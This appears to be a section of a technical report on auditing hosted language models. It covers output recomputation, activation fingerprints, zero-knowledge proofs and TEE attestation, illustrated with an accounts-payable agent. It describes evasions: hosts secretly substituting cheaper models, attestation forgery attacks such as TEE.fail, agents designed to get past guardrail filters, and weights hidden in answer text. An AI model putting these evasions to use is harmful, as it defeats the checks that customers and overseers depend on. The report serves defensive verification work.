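### What a pass or a failure allows one to say

| Reference and result | What the auditor can say | What the auditor can't say |
|---|---|---|
| Verified open weights, pass | We found no difference from the permitted configurations on these prompts and dates, and would probably have caught the substitutes in our rehearsal | The host runs these exact weights for every request |
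| Verified open weights, failure | The answers are unlikely to come from the claimed model in any permitted configuration | The host cheated, or which model it used |
| Developer's API, reseller passes | We couldn't distinguish the reseller from the developer's API | Either one runs the version that the developer evaluated |
| Same API in March, October fails | The service's answers have changed since March | The weights have changed, or the agent has become less safe |

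A pass covers only the model, not the rest of the agent, so the vendor still has to rerun the security tests.

The evidence is weakest when the developer of a closed model also hosts it. The auditor has no public weights to run and no source closer to the original, so every reference sample comes from the company under audit. If the developer had evaluated one version and served another from the first day, the March and October answers would still match.

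The developer could help by giving an auditor access before release. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose placing a secret statistical watermark in the summaries of a model's reasoning, so that an auditor with the key can check for it later. But the watermark covers only the summary, so a provider that generates summaries separately could still have another model write the answer.

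## Checking outputs by recomputing them

The tests in the previous section compare large sets of answers, so they can't settle whether a single answer came from the claimed model. A verifier who has the model's weights can come much closer to settling this. Suppose the accounts-payable vendor has downloaded the open-weight model that its hosting company claims to run. The vendor can take an answer the host gave last week, run the same input through its own copy and check whether the model would have produced that text. It doesn't need to send the host any test prompts, so the host can't tell that it is being audited.

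Checking an answer this way is also faster than generating it. A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The verifier already has the whole text, so it can process every position in one parallel pass. *DiFR* reports that this often gives three to five times the throughput of generation.

### Why an honest host fails an exact comparison

Cai and colleagues found that word-for-word comparison fails even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token. It fails because computers round the numbers in a model's calculations to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 disappears in the rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

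Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the order of addition changes mainly because servers process several customers' requests together in batches of varying size. The programs that run on the GPU, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. An invoice that arrives at a busy hour can therefore produce slightly different numbers from the same invoice at night. Engineers often attribute the changing order to GPU cores that finish at unpredictable times, but the paper argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result.

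To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Once two responses differ by a token, the rest of the text can differ too.

With kernels that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, such kernels, which Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimize, raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the serving program SGLang has since adopted the approach. But the results still depend on the GPU type and the software version, so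 an exact comparison works only if the vendor copies the host's whole set-up. Most verifiers therefore need a method that tolerates small differences.

### Replaying the random choices

At temperatures above 0, the random numbers that help choose each token come from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, relies on this and suits software such as vLLM that uses Gumbel-Max sampling. In this kind of sampling, the model gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit. The software then draws a random number for each candidate, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the logit and picks the token with the highest total.

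Suppose only two tokens are in contention and the temperature is 1:

| Next token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pay" | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| "hold" | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

The expected token is "hold", which scores 0. If the host returned "pay" instead, the score is 5.5 − 5.2 = 0.3. A test without the seed would not flag "pay", because the model would choose it about 60% of the time. With the seed, "pay" is the wrong token, but by a small margin that rounding might explain. A gap of 4 would be much harder to explain by rounding.

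The full check goes as follows:

1. The host and the verifier agree on the weights, precision, sampling settings and seed.
2. The host answers requests as usual.
3. The verifier runs its copy over each prompt and answer, recreates the noise from the seed and calculates the gap for every token.
4. The verifier caps extreme gaps, so that a few rare tokens can't dominate, and averages the rest over a batch of tokens.
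5. The verifier compares the average with a threshold set beforehand on honest runs.

In honest runs of two 8-billion-parameter models, about 99% of the host's tokens matched the verifier's. Even 4-bit copies of those models picked the expected token about 92% of the time, so most tokens give no evidence of a swap, and the verifier has to average over many tokens.

The table shows how well the averages separated honest from altered versions of Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models tested. AUC is the chance that a batch from the altered version scores worse than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The KV cache stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, and hosts sometimes compress it to save memory.

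| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

*DiFR* also reports that Token-DiFR detects 8-bit weights, which the rank test largely missed, within a few thousand tokens.

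Fixing the seed also makes cheating harder. Without a fixed seed, a verifier could still measure how unlikely the answers are under the claimed model. But a host running a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B can lower the temperature until its answers are, on average, as likely as the original's. With this adjustment, the simpler measure detected the copy at a rate near chance, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

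Averaging over thousands of tokens can hide rare faults, though. If the host diverts one answer in ten to a cheaper model, the average gap rises by only about a tenth as much as if it diverted every answer. *DiFR* offers one remedy, which is to count only the very largest gaps. On Qwen3-30B, this detected a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens and that the plain average had missed.

### When the GPUs differ

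For the two smaller models, using a different type of GPU from the verifier's made almost no difference. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one token in 1,000 had a gap as large as 0.3. For Qwen3-30B, when the host used Nvidia A100 GPUs and the verifier used the newer H200, about one honest token in 100 had a gap above 0.6. That extra noise made the small temperature change in the table so hard to detect. When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

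Different serving software had a larger effect. Excluding tokens that the sampling settings ruled out, honest runs of Qwen3-30B on Hugging Face's software had an average gap of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit copy on vLLM. The main results exclude the Hugging Face runs because the difference seemed too large to be harmless noise. That choice is defensible, but an honest host could then fail the check because of the software it uses. When those runs were counted as honest, the method still caught the 4-bit copy but was poor at detecting the 8-bit KV cache. The accounts-payable vendor should therefore agree with its host on acceptable GPUs and serving software, and calibrate the threshold on those.

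The seed can also be an obstacle, because the host has to accept one with each request and disclose how it uses the seed. Hugging Face's software, for example, lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token on which a single random number falls. Token-DiFR has a version for this method, but the verifier has to know which sampling method the host uses. *DiFR* also didn't test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. To check outputs generated this way, a verifier would need a record of which tokens the large model accepted.

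### Checks at temperature zero only

At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise to recreate, so anyone with the open weights can check a host today without its cooperation. In November 2025, *DiFR* sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B and scored how far their outputs were from a 16-bit reference. Groq's score was between those of the 16-bit model and a version with an 8-bit KV cache, which fits its advertised precision. Silicon Flow's was close to that of the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template and system prompt, which probably explain much of the difference, so their scores are poor evidence that they served a worse model.

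A dishonest host could serve the real model only at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other setting. A customer who spot-checks at temperature 0 but works at 0.7 would miss the substitution. The accounts-payable vendor is much less exposed because its manifest sets the temperature to 0 for real invoices too. It can recompute a random sample of its ordinary traffic, and the host can't tell from the temperature which answers will be checked. The vendor needs the complete output, including any reasoning before the final answer, because every token affects the ones after it.

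### Fingerprints of the model's activations

Small changes inside a model are hard to detect from its token choices alone, so some methods also use its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The host can save a compact fingerprint of these activations, and the verifier can compare it with activations from its own copy of the model.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host records the 128 largest activations in the final layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs the largest ones least. It encodes their values and positions as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for the full activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The verifier recomputes the activations and accepts the answer if the differences stay below fixed limits. In tests on three models, Ong and colleagues report no errors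 in detecting a changed model, prompt or precision, and the limits allowed for differences between GPUs.

*DiFR* disputes part of this, finding that a single limit for all models misses minor changes such as quantization. With the comparison calibrated for each model, the same fingerprints were enough to detect a 4-bit copy within relatively few tokens. The weakness therefore seems to be in the fixed limits rather than the recorded data.

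Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, uses a shared seed to generate a random matrix that compresses thousands of activations into, say, eight numbers. The verifier measures the distance between the host's numbers and its own. Two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy with an AUC above 0.999. Activation-DiFR needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Neither method requires the host to share its sampling seed.

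But matching activations show only that the claimed model could have processed the text, not that it generated it. A host could have a small model or a person write "hold the invoice", then run the large model once over the finished sentence and submit genuine fingerprints. *DiFR* suggests that this would cost the host as much as generating the text with the large model, but that seems too optimistic, because running a model over finished text is several times cheaper than generating it.

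In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with answers generated on computers that strangers contributed. They required a TOPLOC fingerprint for every answer, which slowed generation by only about 1%. They added another check to catch answers from a smaller model, based on the probability that the large model gave to each chosen token. Honest answers mostly contain tokens with probabilities near 1, while a smaller model's text adds a second cluster near 0. Contributors could also save money by stopping early, so an answer that ended before the length limit passed only if the large model had given the end marker a probability above 10%.

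### Who can run these checks

Anyone with a suitable GPU and the exact input can recompute an open-weight model's answers. With a closed model, the provider can run this check on its own servers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a separate, isolated server that recomputes answers from the provider's main servers. The threat they address is an intruder who hides pieces of the stolen weights in the word choices of ordinary answers. Fixing the random seed leaves few alternative words that would pass the check, so the intruder can hide less data in each answer. They estimate that the check would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

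The same server would flag faults such as the Anthropic bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. A customer would still have to trust the provider to report the server's results accurately.

An auditor with access to the closed weights could compare their hash with the record of the evaluated version, then recompute answers that customers had received. Together, these checks would link an evaluation to a customer's answer, a link that no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered. The customers should supply the answers, since a provider could select only those that came from the evaluated model. The provider would also have to disclose its hidden system prompt to the auditor, because recomputing an answer requires the full input.

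### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof would make that access unnecessary. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the host sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given input. The customer can check the proof but learns nothing else about the weights. In principle, a developer could commit to the model it evaluated in March and prove that the same model produced an answer in October.

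The amount of computation required has kept this out of ordinary use. *DiFR* reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 986 seconds to commit to the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it, but Ong and colleagues describe these as the times to create and to check a proof. If each token needed a separate 803-second proof, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove. Newer work suggests this estimate is too pessimistic. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) doubled the input to a small model from 8 to 16 tokens, and the proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because the weights account for most of the proving work.

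Lim and Yong reduce the cost further by proving only part of the computation:

1. The host divides the run into chunks and commits to the numbers passed between them.
2. A random challenge then selects some of the chunks.
3. The host proves those chunks, along with the ones that connect to the prompt and the answer.

For Llama-2-70B, the host proved 5 of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds, and the verifier checked the proof in 46.3 seconds without the weights. Only three of the five were chosen at random from the other 161, so an audit has a 1.9% chance of catching a single false chunk among those 161. Reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same falsification. The random selection must also come from outside the host, after the host has committed. If the host could derive the selection alone, it could keep changing its commitment until the selection missed the false chunk. Each attempt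 would take 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small model.

This system doesn't yet keep the weights secret, since Lim and Yong make no zero-knowledge claim for it. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In their tests, that version and the ordinary one had the same most likely next token about 85% of the time. The proofs would cover the accounts-payable agent only if the host served the whole-number version and the March testers had tested that version.

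## Proving what is running with hardware attestation

Special hardware can link an answer to a particular model without revealing the model's weights. This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the customer has to trust the company that made the chip.

The hardware creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, which is an isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the cloud provider that runs the chip from the manufacturer that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which code the TEE has loaded, and someone elsewhere can check it.

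### From loading the code to sending an invoice

Suppose the accounts-payable vendor's hosting company runs the open-weight model in a TEE. A connection then starts like this:

1. The host loads a software image into the TEE, and the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The program in the TEE creates a new key for encrypted connections. The secret half never leaves the TEE.
3. The vendor's client sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
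4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash that identifies the connection key.
5. The client checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the TEE isn't in debug mode, which would let the host look inside.
6. The client compares the measurement with the value it expects, and the nonce and key with those of the current connection.
7. If everything matches, the client encrypts the invoice and sends it.

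Without the nonce, the host could replay a report from March after changing the software, and without the key, it could pass on a genuine report from one machine while reading the invoices on another. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) also stress in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the client should check the report before sending the invoice, because checking afterwards is too late to keep the invoice from being exposed.

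### What the measurement has to cover

If the measured image contains only the serving program, which loads whatever weights file the host supplies, the host could replace the 16-bit model with a 4-bit copy without changing the measurement. It could also edit a system prompt stored in a separate settings file, or switch off a filter. The weights, system prompt and filter settings each have to be part of the measured image, or the measured program has to check their hashes.

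*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such a design for a public agency that uses an LLM to help score grant proposals. The measurement combines hashes of the serving program, the weights, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the security settings. A verifier compares it with a signed manifest of the approved versions. The accounts-payable vendor could use its March manifest the same way, with the filter, its threshold and the sampling settings included.

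Weights are usually too large to put in the image, so the TEE receives them after it starts. The measured program hashes them on arrival and stops if the hash is wrong. The host can't remove this check without changing the measurement.

Bicakci's design also produces a signed record for every answer, linking the original document, the cleaned-up text the model received, the measurement and the output. A similar record for an invoice would show months later which version had read the email and whether anybody had altered the output.

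Designers can easily overlook something that needs measuring. One example is BadAML, an attack described in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. When a protected virtual machine starts, the host supplies tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain code, which the machine's operating system runs with access to the machine's private memory. If nobody measures the tables, a malicious host can use this code to take control of the machine while the measurement stays correct.

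### Where the expected value comes from

If the host supplies the expected measurement, a match shows only that the host runs the program it chose. That program could send a copy of every invoice to a competitor. The expected measurement is informative only if someone the vendor trusts has read the source code and can show that the code produces that measurement.

Checking that an image was built from particular source code requires a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into an identical image every time. Ordinary builds often don't, for example because they include the time of the build. In the procedure that Xie and colleagues propose, the client or its auditor reads the source, rebuilds the image and compares the result with the operator's signed value. The client also checks that a public, append-only log contains the value, so that the operator can't show different customers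 different versions.

Reading the code is realistic only if it is short. The trusted part of Xie and colleagues' system has 851 lines. They planted ten faults and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The trial was small, and a dishonest author would probably hide a fault more carefully.

The large cloud providers don't yet allow such a check of everything beneath the customer's own software. According to the Ritual employee's post, Google publishes the start-up firmware of its protected machines but not the firmware's source code. Microsoft has published the source code of the equivalent layer in Azure, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from it. The vendor has to trust these companies for that part of the system.

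### Linking a test result to the running model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use attestation to connect a safety test with the model that later answers customers:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and test data.
2. A TEE starts and proves what it is running. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's files.
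3. The TEE hashes the model, code and data, runs the test in a sandbox and signs a statement that links the hashes to the score. A public log stores the statement.
4. The TEE that later serves customers hashes the model it receives and refuses to run it if the hash differs from the one in the log.
5. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

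Hardware attestation would close the gap Abraham and Bucknall found between evaluations and individual answers. It would also let a developer keep its weights secret and an auditor its test questions.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time required using CPUs instead of GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
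|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| The same without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 2.2 times as much as processor inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the second figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.

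Most of that gap comes from running without a GPU. Newer GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 have a protected mode of their own, which Schnabl and colleagues expected to reduce the overhead to as little as 5 times, though they did not measure it. They also noted that this mode couldn't yet combine several GPUs, which rules out the largest models. Bicakci points out that the overhead depends on the workload, including input length, and recommends measuring it in the intended deployment. The accounts-payable vendor should therefore time its own invoices on the host's protected GPUs before agreeing to a price.

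The protocol allows a developer to test a compressed copy of a model and deploy the full version, with an attestation that one came from the other. This option weakens the link between the tested model and the deployed one because the two can behave differently, although Schnabl and colleagues call the test of the copy a valid approximation. In their experiment, the 4-bit model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the 16-bit model 58.9%, though the two set-ups also differed in the length of text they could handle. A buyer should ask for a test of the version it will use.

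### Proving that a filter ran

A software vendor may want to keep its agent private and still show that a known safety filter is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) proposed putting an open-source filter, or guardrail, in the measured image. The developer's agent is then loaded as a secret, unmeasured input. The filter examines everything that goes in or out, and the TEE signs a hash of the user's input and the response. Anyone with the filter's source code can check the signature.

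The team ran agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on Nitro Enclaves. Answers and filter checks took 25–38% longer than without the TEE, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as the smallest one that could run the agent, but still less than $5 a day. In simulated attacks, verification failed every time the attacker altered the filter, the signed document or the response.

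Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. In their tests, the filter Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful text, caught only 54% of unsafe cases, and a valid proof would accompany the ones it missed. A malicious developer can also study the open-source filter and design the agent to get past it. If the measured program has a flaw that lets the agent run commands in the enclave, the agent could bypass the filter completely. Jin and colleagues suggest keeping only the prompts private, because prompts can't execute.

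Their experiment also used outside services for every model call, including calls to Llama Guard. The proof therefore showed that the program had sent text to a service offering Llama Guard, and the verifier had to trust that service to run the right model.

### Routers that can't read the traffic

The gateways described earlier, also called routers, normally decrypt each request, so a router can steal credentials or rewrite a tool call as well as substitute a model. For example, it could change the amount in an accounts-payable agent's payment request.

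In June 2026, Xie and colleagues presented AEGIS, a router that decrypts traffic only inside an enclave, which passes on the request and the answer unchanged. The operator still handles accounts and billing, but it can choose only among destinations built into the measured image. Four kinds of attack that worked on an ordinary router failed on AEGIS. For a small request, the whole relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, 2.0 of which came from using the enclave.

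This would stop a reseller from replacing the model named in a request before it reaches the provider. Xie and colleagues assume the provider is honest, so it wouldn't stop the provider from substituting a model. The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use these to reconstruct some of the text. A dishonest reseller has no reason to install AEGIS, so customers would have to insist on it.

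### The accounts-payable agent, part by part

| Part | What attestation can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, fixed plan, payment limits | The tested code is running | Faults in that code |
| System prompt, filter, sampling settings | They match the manifest | Whether the filter catches an attack |
| Open-weight model in a TEE | The weights match the tested hash | How it handles a new invoice |
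| Closed model behind an API | Which address received the request | Snapshot, precision, hidden prompt, provider's filters |
| Order database and supplier register | Which program reads them | False entries |
| Bank and other companies' tools | Which address the agent contacted | What happens there |
| Memory written after the start | Its hash, if the harness records one for each run | Whether the notes are true |

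The row on closed models describes the largest gap for most vendors. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution, which uses a notarized record of the encrypted connection to show that an answer came from the provider's API. Calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. The record would prevent the vendor from inventing an answer or getting it from a cheaper company. But Grigor and colleagues assume that the API works as described, so the record can't show which model produced the answer. The vendor could also withhold an answer it didn't like, because the method authenticates only what someone chooses to show. To close the gap, the model's developer would have to run the model in a TEE and publish a measurement.

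Xie and colleagues note that if a TEE stores data outside itself, the host may be able to restore an older version. The rebuilt agent keeps a running total of the day's payments to enforce its daily cap. If the host replaced the total at noon with a copy from early morning, the agent could spend the cap twice. Attestation would not reveal the swap, because the stored copy and the program's measurement would both be genuine. The payment service should therefore take the total from the bank's record.

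### What buyers can get now

According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, a program on the customer's side of its Model Vault Encrypted service checks the processor and GPU evidence and sends nothing if a check fails. On AMD processors, the program sends a fresh nonce each time it fetches the encryption key. On Intel processors, it accepts a signed token that Intel issues after its own check and that expires within minutes. The customer's application can also verify a certificate for each response. The green shield in Cohere's app is only a status display, and Cohere warns customers not to rely on it.

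The checks cover the firmware, the operating system, the GPU and the software that serves the model. Cohere doesn't list the weights. The measurement of the serving software might include them or a hash of them, but a buyer who wants to know whether the model has changed since March should get written confirmation that it does. Cohere also decides which measurements to approve, although it publishes its policies for AMD machines in a signed public log. A successful check therefore shows that the buyer is connected to a system Cohere has approved, which may be newer than the one the buyer tested.

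Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that comes closer to what the buyer needs, because its published policy names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers, is a similar service. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to it because both let outsiders inspect the software.

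### A forged report for less than 1,000 dollars

In October 2025, researchers showed that somebody with access to the server can forge the whole chain of evidence. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than 1,000 dollars. An earlier estimate for a similar set-up was about 170,000 dollars. On Intel systems, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker inserts a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through.
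2. The same data in the same place always looks the same after encryption, so the attacker can build a dictionary of encrypted values.
3. The attacker has the machine sign a report. During signing, the software looks up entries in a table, and the choice of entries depends on the secret key. Matching them to the dictionary reveals the key.
4. With the key, the attacker can sign a report containing any measurement, on a machine with no protection at all.

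The keys came from fully updated machines, so the forged reports received Intel's highest trust rating. The attack also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer as their own, and passed the check while running an LLM application without any protection. SecurityWeek quotes them explaining that the processor's protected virtual machine is the trust anchor for the GPU. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine. This is serious, but it is not the same as forging AMD's attestation.

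The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice. Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD takes the same position and plans no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

That answer is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about outside hackers, but not for the accounts-payable vendor, who wants attestation because it doubts the host. The host has physical access to the servers and could save far more than 1,000 dollars by serving a cheaper model. It could send the vendor a report with the March measurement while running a 4-bit copy, and all seven steps at the start of this section would still succeed.

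Attestation is more useful if the party under suspicion only rents its machines, because a reseller that uses a large cloud provider can't open the servers. But the vendor then needs evidence that the machine is in that cloud, which a manufacturer's signature doesn't provide. The Ritual employee points out in the post that anybody could run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement, and the report would look the same as one from Google's data centre.

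Amazon signs the reports for Nitro Enclaves itself, so they show where the enclave is. But according to the same post, Nitro doesn't encrypt memory or protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Schnabl and colleagues, by contrast, describe it as having memory encryption. The experiments with audits, filters and routers all used Nitro, so their results depend on trusting Amazon. That seems acceptable when checking a small software vendor.

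### Fixes and newer attacks

Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking where a machine is, or accepting only specific processors in places known to be secure. Intel has specified a way for a data-centre operator to sign for the processors it controls, but according to the Ritual employee's post, the tools weren't yet available in 2026. A project called Proof of Cloud sends people to verify where machines are, which is slow but doesn't require trusting the operator. If the data centre's owner is under suspicion, its signature adds nothing, and only an outside witness or a tamper-resistant machine would help.

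Several attacks published since then need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of protected virtual machines on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes Staleus, which gives a malicious host similar access to a machine that has passed attestation. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated StackWarp, another attack on its protection, as low severity. These attacks are harder to dismiss than TEE.fail because AMD designed the protection to keep out malicious hosts.

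The Hacker News (2026) reports two more attacks on AMD servers, Mior and Skyfall. AMD has listed fixes dated 12 August, but it plans to give server makers the full firmware for Skyfall only in November and for Mior in December. On 14 September, the same outlet reported DDRop, an attack on both Intel's and AMD's protection. Because an attestation report includes firmware versions, a client can refuse machines that lack the latest fixes. The vendor should raise the minimum firmware version it accepts whenever a fix comes out, though it may then have no machine it can use until the host installs the fix.

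Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a cheater would have to break all of them. This strengthens the evidence but makes secrets less safe, because breaking any one TEE is enough to expose the model or the test questions. With an open-weight model, the vendor can instead recompute a random sample of the host's answers. That would reveal a substituted model even if the host had forged a perfect attestation report.
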